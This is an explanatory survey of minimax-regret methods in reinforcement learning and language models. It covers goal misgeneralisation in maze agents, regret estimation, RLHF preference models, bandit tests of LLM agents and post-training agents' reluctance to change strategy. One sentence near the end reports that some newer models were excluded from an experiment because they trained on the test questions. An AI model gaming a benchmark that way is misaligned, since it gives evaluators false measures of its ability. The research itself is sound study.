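Training on high-regret levels may also affect which goal an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers a mouse that earns a reward of 1 for finding the cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the *true goal*, "go to the cheese", and a *proxy goal*, "go to the ...", usually lead to the same behaviour. The mouse may learn either one. If it learns the proxy goal, it will run skilfully to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

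Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return only 0.01 below the best possible, so training for average return may never correct this behaviour. But its worst-case regret is 1, the highest possible, because it earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that chooses levels with high regret would keep placing the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learned to go to it.

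Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about each objective. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal falls short of ideal by more than a given amount C under the true goal. In all other levels, every policy that is ideal for the proxy goal is also ideal for the true goal. All returns are between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment.

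- **Average return.** Suppose training guarantees only a policy within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, some policy meets this standard, pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 0.99 and C = 0.9, the shortfall is more than 0.89.
- **Worst-case regret.** If a policy's worst-case expected regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return after deployment is within ε of the best, whatever the mix of levels.

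The second theorem holds because the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy could therefore play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels.

The first theorem shows that a bad policy can pass the test, but not that training will produce one. The second theorem also requires much more of training, because keeping regret below 0.01 on every level is harder than keeping the average below 0.01. Regret-based training needs an adversary that can find the levels where the agent fails. If the levels it finds are only close to the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

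The designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing, but the generator must be able to produce such levels, and the reward must be correct in them. A designer who never imagined the cheese outside the corner might have rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner. The mouse would then have no measured regret on any level for the adversary to find.

### Where regret-based training worked and failed

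Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The table shows roughly how large this share had to be before agents trained with domain randomisation learned the true goal.

| Environment | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
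|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns rewards by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. An agent that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more keys than it can use.

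They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods. *Prioritised level replay* draws levels at random, stores those with the highest regret and trains on them repeatedly. *ACCEL* also randomly edits stored levels to produce similar ones. Each regret-based method used either the exact regret, which a graph algorithm could calculate in these small worlds, or an estimate based on the agent's best past result on the level.

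In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method taught the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three environments, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But with estimated regret, it did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. An agent rarely opens many chests by luck when there are only three, so its best past result was too low, which made the regret estimate much too low.

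The methods also became less reliable as distinguishing levels became rarer. Prioritised replay cannot store a level that the generator has never produced, and ACCEL's standard edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL was able to prevent the mistake even if the generator produced no distinguishing levels.

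### Estimating regret

Outside such small worlds, the best possible return is usually unknown, so the adversary has to estimate regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, describe three common ways to do so:

- Train a second agent and measure how much better it does on the level.
- Take the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtract the return it now expects. This is the *maximum Monte Carlo* estimate.
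- Average the agent's pleasant surprises, meaning the amounts by which it did better than it expected, and count disappointments as zero. This is *positive value loss*.

Maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss can both miss the levels where the agent has most to learn. Suppose the agent solves a maze in 1% of attempts and a solution is worth 1, so that its regret is 0.99. There is an 82% chance that it fails 20 times in a row, in which case its highest return is 0 and the maximum Monte Carlo estimate detects no regret. Positive value loss has a similar fault, because returns rarely exceed the agent's predictions on a level that is harder than it expected.

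Research published in 2024 found that estimates of regret rose with the agent's success rate and not with its actual regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. One response is to choose levels by *learnability* instead of estimated regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. It is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time, which is why *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts it.

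Unlike regret, though, learnability does not protect against rare failures. If the corner-seeking mouse never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, p is 0 on those levels, so their learnability is also 0, while their regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied how this approach affects goal misgeneralisation.

Mead and colleagues propose another estimate of regret, *maximised negative advantage*, which uses the agent's own predictions. Suppose an agent predicts a return of 0.5 at the start of a maze and 0.8 after picking up a key, but takes a wrong turn and earns nothing. If the prediction of 0.8 was accurate and the maze involves no chance, some policy could have earned at least 0.8. The estimated regret for the whole attempt is therefore 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The full formula also averages such gaps over shorter stretches.

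An agent that is too optimistic about an impossible level would produce a high estimate there, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This removes impossible levels, but also solvable ones where the agent has always failed, which may include the levels that would reveal a wrong goal.

They combined the estimate with a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it. This generator gets feedback on each part of the maze, while one that designs the whole maze in advance gets only a single score at the end. In ordinary mazes, the new generator did about as well as the best replay methods. In mazes with a locked door it did better, and its advantage increased as the training mazes grew from 13 × 13 to 21 × 21 squares, because random generators seldom produced large mazes where the agent needed the key. Choosing levels by learnability worked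 poorly in the locked-door mazes. Training with the new generator took about four times as long. The method also requires knowing which parts of a level the agent can see, which is harder in 3D games or robotics.

### When learning stalls

Even with exact regret, the adversary can choose levels that teach the agent nothing. Beukman and colleagues give an example with two kinds of level. In a *T-maze*, the goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the agent cannot see which. It earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. In an ordinary maze, it earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

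An agent that turns left or right with equal probability in the T-maze earns 0 on average, while one that knew where the goal was would earn 1. Its expected regret is 1 wherever the goal is, and no policy can guarantee less. Regret in an ordinary maze cannot exceed 0.9, so the adversary proposes only T-mazes. The agent may therefore never learn to solve an ordinary maze, although its worst-case regret is already as low as possible. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

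Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorem by assuming the agent can see the whole level. Their version for hidden levels adds to its bound the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve. That regret is 1 here, so the guarantee holds even if the agent fails in every ordinary maze.

Beukman and colleagues propose to continue after the first game has ended:

1. Train the agent and the adversary until neither can improve.
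2. Set aside the levels that the adversary was using, and fix the agent's behaviour in every situation it could meet in them.
3. Play the game again on the remaining levels, changing only the rest of the agent's behaviour.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

In the example, the agent's policy of tossing a coin in the T-mazes becomes fixed, and the agent then learns the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that each repetition keeps the original bound on worst-case regret and never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels. In experiments where the agent could not avoid high regret on some levels, their algorithm, *ReMiDi*, did much better than standard regret-based training.

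The refinement helps only if the agent can tell the two kinds of level apart. If an ordinary maze looked exactly like a T-maze, the agent would have to keep choosing at random there. When there are very many levels, repeating the game until none remain is impractical, so a designer has to decide when to stop.

### Choosing data for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice between sources of training data, such as mathematics, code and general conversation. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, aim to improve whichever source the model is currently worst at. Their measure of regret after T training steps is

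(the sum over all steps of the worst source's loss) − T × (the lowest worst-source loss that any model could achieve).

This regret differs from regret in environment design. The second term is the same whatever the training program does, so minimising this regret means minimising the worst source's loss. Suppose the loss on code is 2.1 and cannot fall below 2.0, while the loss on mathematics is 1.5 and could fall to 0.5. Zang and colleagues' method concentrates on code because its loss is higher. An adversary that measured each source against its own best possible loss would choose mathematics, where the gap is 1.0 rather than 0.1.

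The method treats the choice of data source as a bandit problem. A form of UCB that gradually discounts old results picks the source with the highest plausible loss, and the model trains on a batch from it. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, regret grows like K^(1/4)T^(3/4) for K sources and T steps. With 4 sources and 10,000 steps, that is about 1,400, or 0.14 per step. The proof assumes convex losses, but neural network losses are not convex.

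The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the method and for drawing equally from all sources, in four of the six main experiments.

| Training task and model | Worst source, equal draws | Worst source, new method | Average, equal draws | Average, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Preferences between answers, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
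| Reasoning puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| Common-sense questions, GLM4-9B | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

The worst source improved every time, though this sometimes lowered the average slightly. The method added almost no training time, but the largest model tested had only 9 billion parameters.

*AutoMixAlign*, which Zang and colleagues compared with their own method, is closer to environment design. It trains a specialist model on each source and measures how far the main model falls short of that specialist. On the Qwen2.5-3B task, one version of *AutoMixAlign* reached 80.3% on the worst source, compared with 79.3% for Zang and colleagues' method. The two were practically equal on the same task with a Llama model. Measuring the shortfall on each source therefore brought little benefit here, and it requires an extra model for every source.

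### Do people's preferences express regret?

Developers also train AI systems on human judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a person sees two short segments of behaviour and says which is better, and a program infers a reward function from many such choices. The program needs a model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that they compare the sums of the rewards within the segments:

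P(prefer segment 1) = logistic(reward sum of 1 − reward sum of 2),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead:

P(prefer segment 1) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1).

If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment of behaviour is the best return possible from its start, minus the sum of the rewards in the segment and the best return still possible from its end. Regret measures how far the behaviour departs from the best policy.

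Suppose a van loses 1 for every step and is five steps from its destination, so its best possible return is −5. In one segment it moves two steps closer, and in the other two steps away.

| Segment | Rewards in the segment | Best return from its end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps closer | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The usual model compares the sums of rewards, which are equal here, so it predicts that people will be indifferent. The regret model predicts that about 98% will prefer the van that moves closer. When actions have uncertain results, the regret model scores each action by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket that is worth less on average than its price counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

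Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They may not be enough if people choose by the sum of rewards. For example, adding 2 to every reward doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length, but it turns the van's loss of 1 per step into a gain of 1, so the best policy becomes to avoid the destination.

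The study tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who had first learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game. The regret model assigned a typical probability of 57% to the choices people made, compared with 54% for the reward-sum model and 50% for a coin toss. It also needed fewer choices to learn a nearly optimal policy, although both models learned one from larger samples. This is fair evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a segment, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Actions in the game had predictable results, so the study could not show whether people ignore good and bad luck, as the regret model assumes.

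*SP3O* (2026) points out that the regret model also requires the people making the comparisons to know, or be able to estimate, how much worse each action is than the best one. The paper proposes a model that requires them only to understand what the policy they are judging will lead to.

People who know the best policy may still give unhelpful feedback if the agent can't follow that policy. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along a cliff, which is the best route only for a car that never slips. They simulated agents that sometimes moved at random and trained them on artificial preferences. The table shows the agents' average return.

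| Share of random moves | Preferences assume no random moves | Preferences assume the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Comparing the agent with perfect behaviour worked better at 10% but worse at 30% and 50%, where agents learned to walk beside the cliff and often fell. Dandekar and colleagues also found that people's beliefs about an agent affect their choices. People who had watched a video of a self-driving car crashing preferred safer driving more often than people who had watched it drive well. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

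For language models, the choice between the two preference models may not change the training. Knox (2023), in *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, argues that the usual method, in which people compare single responses, follows from either model. Deriving it from reward sums requires assuming that nothing after the current response matters, but deriving it from regret does not, because a response's regret already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation.

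Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) do change the training in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. Their method, RePO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model directly to make preferred answers more likely. RePO also accounts for how the model that wrote an answer was likely to continue after each step. The table compares both methods with KTO, which is based on the idea that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. The models are versions of Qwen3, and higher scores are better.

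| Test | DPO | RePO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat), 1.7B model | 23.9 | 36.6 | 34.7 |
| Arena-Hard (chat), 4B model | 44.5 | 60.1 | 63.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics), 1.7B model | 77.3 | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| MATH (mathematics), 4B model | 56.7 | 65.5 | 67.4 |

RePO clearly improves on DPO, but KTO does about as well without using regret. These results are also weak evidence of how people judge, because the chat preferences came from a synthetic dataset and the mathematics preferences were based only on whether answers were correct.

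## How language-model agents perform when regret is measured

A language model trained on preferences that reflect regret may still have high regret when it acts. Researchers measure this regret by having the model choose repeatedly in an environment they built, so that they know what reward every choice would have given.

### Measuring regret in written answers

The usual test is a bandit problem described in words. In each round, the model reads a description of the task and a record of past results, then writes its next choice. A program reads the answer, generates a payoff and adds it to the record. The model's weights do not change during the test, so it can learn only from its prompt. *DORA Explorer* (2026) notes that the program may be unable to interpret the model's answer, a problem that UCB and Thompson sampling do not have. The benchmark is usually the arm with the highest average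 payoff, so the measure is pseudo-regret.

A language model's regret depends on whether it reads every past payoff or only the number of pulls and the average payoff for each arm. It also depends on how the task is worded. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 and other models of its time to maximise reward either by "pulling the arm with the highest probability of success" or by "finding out which arm" that was. With the first wording, the models often settled early on a poor arm. The second lowered their regret, but GPT-4 still struggled when two arms' success rates differed by only 0.2.

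No test of finite length can prove that regret is sublinear. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, proposed two statistical checks:

- Count how often regret per round falls from one round to the next. If it falls in 18 of 24 steps, for example, a fair coin would do as well only about 1% of the time.
- Plot the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of the number of rounds and fit a straight line. A slope below 1 suggests sublinear growth, and growth like √T gives a slope of 0.5.

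An agent can have linear regret even if its regret per round keeps falling and its cumulative regret has a slope below 1 on a log-log plot. Suppose its cumulative regret after t rounds is 0.1t + √t. Regret per round falls in every round but never drops below 0.1, and the log-log slope between rounds 100 and 500 is about 0.8. A slope only a little below 1 is therefore weak evidence of sublinear regret.

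### Where GPT-4 had low regret and where it did not

Park and colleagues showed models the losses of both actions after every round and asked for the probability of choosing each action in the next round. They did not mention regret. GPT-4's regret appeared sublinear for most random sequences of losses and for losses that followed a steady trend or a wave. It was sometimes lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms. The results were similar when several models played repeated games against each other.

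In longer tests of 500 rounds, GPT-4o received only each action's total loss. With random losses, the slope of log regret against log rounds was about 0.85 for GPT-4o and about 0.6 for a form of Hedge. If those slopes continued, ten times as many rounds would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about seven and Hedge's by about four.

GPT-4 also did well on the alternating losses that defeat follow the leader, because it recognised the pattern. But its regret appeared to grow linearly on two other sequences. In one, Park and colleagues added noise to the alternating losses, which made the pattern harder to recognise. In the other, an adversary waited for GPT-4's probabilities, then gave a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. This is the attack that defeats any predictable rule. If GPT-4 always gave one of the actions a probability of 70%, its regret would grow by at least 2 per round.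 To avoid this, an agent has to keep its probabilities close to one half, as Hedge does with a low learning rate.

Park and colleagues suggest that models may learn no-regret behaviour from ordinary text. Their explanation assumes, among other things, that the training data often contain an imperfect record of someone's experiences, such as the films they clicked on, followed by their true favourite. Under these assumptions, a model that learns to predict the favourite will act as if it adds random noise to each action's total loss and chooses the action with the lowest result, which is a known no-regret method. GPT-4's choices fitted this explanation well where its regret was low, but not on the two sequences where GPT-4 failed.

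### Good guesses and bad ones

These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested newer models, though not the strongest of 2026, on problems where the arms' names gave a helpful or misleading hint about which arm was best. The table shows results from a clothing task with three arms, after nine turns. Regret is scaled so that 0 means no regret.

| Model | Regret, helpful names | Regret, misleading names | Arms tried, helpful names | Arms tried, misleading names |
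|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With helpful names, OLMo had no regret because its first guess was correct and it never tried another arm. It behaved the same way with misleading names and did as badly as possible. Gemini tried nearly every arm in both cases, so it had some regret even with helpful names but avoided very high regret with misleading ones. A test with only helpful names would rank the three models in the wrong order for an unfamiliar environment.

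### Training models to explore

Developers can also train a model on many bandit problems, so that it learns a general way of exploring. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, did this with two small Qwen 2.5 models. In supervised training, a model imitated worked examples of UCB's calculations. In reinforcement learning, it made its own choices and received one of three rewards:

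- The arm's actual payoff.
- A regret-based reward that depends only on the arm's true average, with 1 for the best arm and 0 for the worst. If three arms average 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, choosing the middle one always earns 0.5, however lucky the pull.
- A reward of 1 for choosing the same arm as UCB, and 0 otherwise.

The reinforcement learning runs lasted 50 rounds and the tests up to 300. The table shows results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model on new problems with five arms. The last column gives the share of test runs in which the agent never chose the best arm from round 150 onwards.

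| Agent | Average payoff | Best arm chosen | Best arm abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the best average so far | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Supervised training | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded with actual payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Regret-based reward | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
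| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |

After training, the model performed close to UCB and Thompson sampling, even when tested on six times as many rounds as in training. The regret-based reward helped somewhat when payoffs were noisy, but a designer can use it only in problems where the true average payoffs are known. Supervised training was less reliable on unfamiliar payoffs. A model trained only on payoffs of 0 and 1 made arithmetic mistakes with negative payoffs.

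The agent that chose the best arm most often also abandoned it in more runs than any other trained agent. It did so in six of 64 runs (9.4%), compared with three of 64 (4.7%) for UCB, and with so few runs that difference could easily be chance. The untrained model never abandoned the best arm, and that difference is less likely to be chance. But the untrained model did not explore well either, because it spread its choices so widely that it earned much less.

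Chen and colleagues traced the early failures to a change in the formula. In their version of UCB, the term added to an arm's average payoff is 0.5√(ln t / n), for an arm tried n times by round t. The model rewarded for matching UCB usually wrote ln(n + 1) in place of ln t. Suppose that after 50 rounds, one arm has averaged 0 over two unlucky pulls and another has averaged 0.5 over 48. UCB rates them at 0.70 and 0.64, so it tries the first arm again. The model's formula rates them at 0.37 and 0.64. The first arm's rating stays at 0.37 until the agent tries it again, so the agent will not return to it while the second arm keeps averaging 0.5.

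The reward did little to correct this error. Late in a run, UCB nearly always takes the arm with the best average, so a model can match most of its choices without learning when to explore.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that reinforcement learning made their models explore more, which looks like the opposite result. The models' behaviour before training may explain the difference. They describe their models as too greedy before training, whereas the untrained Qwen model took the arm with the best average in only 49% of the first 50 rounds. Training could therefore improve average payoff by making the greedy models explore more and the Qwen model explore less.

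### What average regret hides

An agent that sometimes stops exploring too soon can have lower average regret than a more careful one, especially in a short test. Suppose a careful agent has regret of 40 after 300 rounds in every run, and its regret grows logarithmically. A hasty agent has regret of 10 in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth it settles on an arm that gives 0.5 less reward per round than the best arm.

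| Rounds | Careful agent, every run | Hasty agent, average | Hasty agent, worst runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40 | 24 | 150 |
| 3,000 | 56 | 159 | 1,500 |

After 300 rounds, the hasty agent has the lower average regret. After 3,000, its average is much higher, because in one run in ten it keeps choosing the worse arm indefinitely, which makes its average regret grow linearly. Chen and colleagues saw a similar split in their trained agents, which tended to choose the best arm either nearly always or very rarely within a run. Regret figures for such agents should therefore include the share of runs that abandon the best arm, and results from runs as long as the intended use.

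### Regret as the loss function

Park and colleagues proposed training a model directly to reduce its worst-case regret. Their *regret loss* does not require anyone to label the right action. Finding the worst possible sequence of losses is too difficult, so the training program draws N random sequences, calculates the model's regret on each, and takes an average that gives more weight to larger regrets. With regrets R₁ to R_N, one version is

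Σ R_j^(k+1) / Σ R_j^k.

If the regrets are 1, 2 and 4, this gives 3 when k is 1 and about 3.94 when k is 5. As k grows, the result approaches 4, the largest regret.

Small models trained this way had low regret on both sequences where GPT-4 had failed, although GPT-4 still did better in repeated games. Park and colleagues also studied a single layer of *attention*, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. They proved that a simplified layer reproduces a known no-regret algorithm when its settings minimise a version of the regret loss.

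Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, extend this to a layer that produces probabilities over actions. They prove that at certain settings the layer computes the same probabilities as Hedge with a learning rate of roughly 1/√T, and that the regret loss is flat there, so training could stop at those settings. They do not prove that training will reach them. In a small experiment with three actions and 20 rounds, training from random settings came close, and matching the best-fitting version of Hedge would have required moving 2.7% of the probability.

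They also introduce a loss based on swap regret, which counts what the agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. The trained layer has a separate part for each action that outputs what to play instead of it. The agent then plays the probabilities that these replacements would leave unchanged. Suppose the first part would move 20% of action 1's probability to action 2, and the second would move 60% of action 2's probability to action 1. The agent plays action 1 with probability 0.75, because the two movements then cancel (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25 × 0.6).

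Park and Ozdaglar tested this layer against copies of itself in a version of rock-paper-scissors. After 20 rounds, a player could have gained at most 0.063 per round by replacing one action with another. The figure was 0.062 for the classical algorithm that the layer imitates and 0.111 for players who chose uniformly at random. The trained layer needed rescaling by hand to reach 0.063, and its figure was 0.097 without it. The layer received the loss for every action, so it never had to explore. Park and Ozdaglar leave open whether the method works for full-sized language models.

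### When a plain bandit algorithm is enough

Choosing between arms with a language model is slow and expensive, so the model needs to offer something that UCB does not. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on film recommendations, where the agent sees both numbers and text before each choice, using small language models from 2024. In one method, the model simply chose a film. In another, it predicted every film's reward several times, and the program picked the film with the highest average prediction plus one standard deviation. For example, a film with predictions of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 is rated 0.6 + 0.14 = 0.74, which beats a film with five predictions of 0.7, rated 0.7. The table compares these methods with LinUCB, a form of UCB that assumes the reward depends linearly on the information the agent sees.

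| Source of the reward | Regret of LinUCB | Regret when the model chooses | Regret when the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the text | 10.2 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| A language model's judgement | 43.2 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| A linear formula | 36.6 | 190.0 | 65.7 |
| A formula with waves and exponentials | 23.0 | 43.7 | 103.7 |

The language model had a clear advantage only when the reward depended on features of the text. Its lead in the second row is small compared with the variation between runs. A language model also set the rewards there, which may have favoured agents that judge films in a similar way. LinUCB had much lower regret with the linear formula. It also often matched or beat the language models at sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, once another program had turned each message into a list of numbers. Berdica and colleagues recommend trying LinUCB first,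 since it costs less to run, unless the reward clearly depends on judging what a text means.

Language models can also learn from examples of good decisions. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) trained a model on the decisions of optimal policies in a simulated task where an agent decides when to charge a battery and when to work. They also gave the model two examples of optimal play before each new task. The table shows the share of the optimal payoff that each agent lost.

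| Decisions in the task | Random choice | Examples only | Examples and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 15.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 31.1% | 15% |
| 15 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 15% |

Training helped most in the longer tasks, where examples alone were of little use after 15 decisions. But the test mainly measures how well the model follows an expert, rather than how it explores. When the examples showed random play, the trained model lost about 20% over five decisions, compared with 3% when they showed expert play. In an environment that nobody understands, there would be no optimal policy for the model to learn from.

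### Agents that rarely change strategy

Bandit problems are much simpler than the work developers now give agents. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent gets up to ten hours to improve a language model by training it further. The agent writes the code, chooses the data and decides what to try next. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 of these attempts, counting a change of strategy whenever an agent changed the training algorithm, the data source or the sequence of training stages. Of 3,557 steps from one training run to the next, only 74, or 2.1%, changed strategy. In the rest, the agents adjusted details such as the learning rate or the data format.

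Lim and colleagues describe the cost of this with a formula that resembles regret. Let V* be the best score that any strategy could reach, V*(s₁) the best score the agent's first strategy could reach, and V the score it achieved. Then

V* − V = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V].

If the three scores are 80, 65 and 60, better adjustments can recover at most 5 of the missing 20 points, and the other 15 require a new strategy.

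In further experiments, Claude Code, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, had a journal of past results, a library of techniques and a second agent that suggested improvements. Scores rose, but Claude Code adopted all 22 suggestions for adjustments and none of the 21 for a new strategy. In one task, it recorded in its journal that its approach had stopped improving and wrote a program to try a different one, but never ran the program.

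Lim and colleagues then copied one unfinished attempt at each of three tasks and told the agent in the copy to switch to a particular strategy. Each copy beat its original, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider its strategy, it kept the one it had. They chose the moment and the new strategy themselves, so the experiment shows that better strategies were available, but not that switching usually helps. They also left out three newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, because their results varied too much or because the models trained on the test questions. The experiments therefore do not show whether the newest models would respond the same way.

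### Is this the same failure to explore?

A low rate of switching is not necessarily a mistake, because an agent whose first strategy is the best has no reason to leave it. OLMo, for example, lost nothing by staying with one arm when the names were helpful. The agents also averaged fewer than four training runs per attempt, and an agent with few tries left should explore less than one with hundreds.

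A failed experiment does less harm in post-training than in a bandit problem, because the agent can discard it and submit its best model, whereas a poor pull permanently lowers a bandit agent's total payoff. For example, a new strategy with a 20% chance of adding 15 points, and otherwise adding nothing, is worth 3 points on average, more than an adjustment certain to add 1. *PostTrainBench* reports that most agents stopped well before their ten hours were up, so many had time for another attempt.

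The post-training agents kept their first strategy despite bad results, whereas Chen and colleagues' trained agents stopped choosing good arms after a few bad results. In a set of competition mathematics problems where final scores stayed close to zero, even the post-training agent that switched strategy most did so in only 10.6% of steps. This behaviour is more like OLMo's with misleading names. It also resembles what Schmied and colleagues call the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model's actions don't reflect its knowledge.

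To test whether agents explore too little, one could copy many attempts at randomly chosen moments and randomly assign each copy to continue or to switch to a randomly chosen strategy. If switching raised final scores on average, the agents would be staying with their first strategy too long. If it didn't, staying with it would be reasonable, even though a better one sometimes existed.

Different experiments would be needed to show that the cause is the same as in bandit problems. Researchers could give an agent the same scores but label the strategies only A, B and C. If the agent then switched readily, the likely cause would be its prior beliefs about the strategies rather than a general inability to explore. Researchers could also train a model to explore in bandit problems and then give it the post-training task. If the model changed strategy more often, and mainly where its first strategy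 was poor, that would be good evidence of a common cause.
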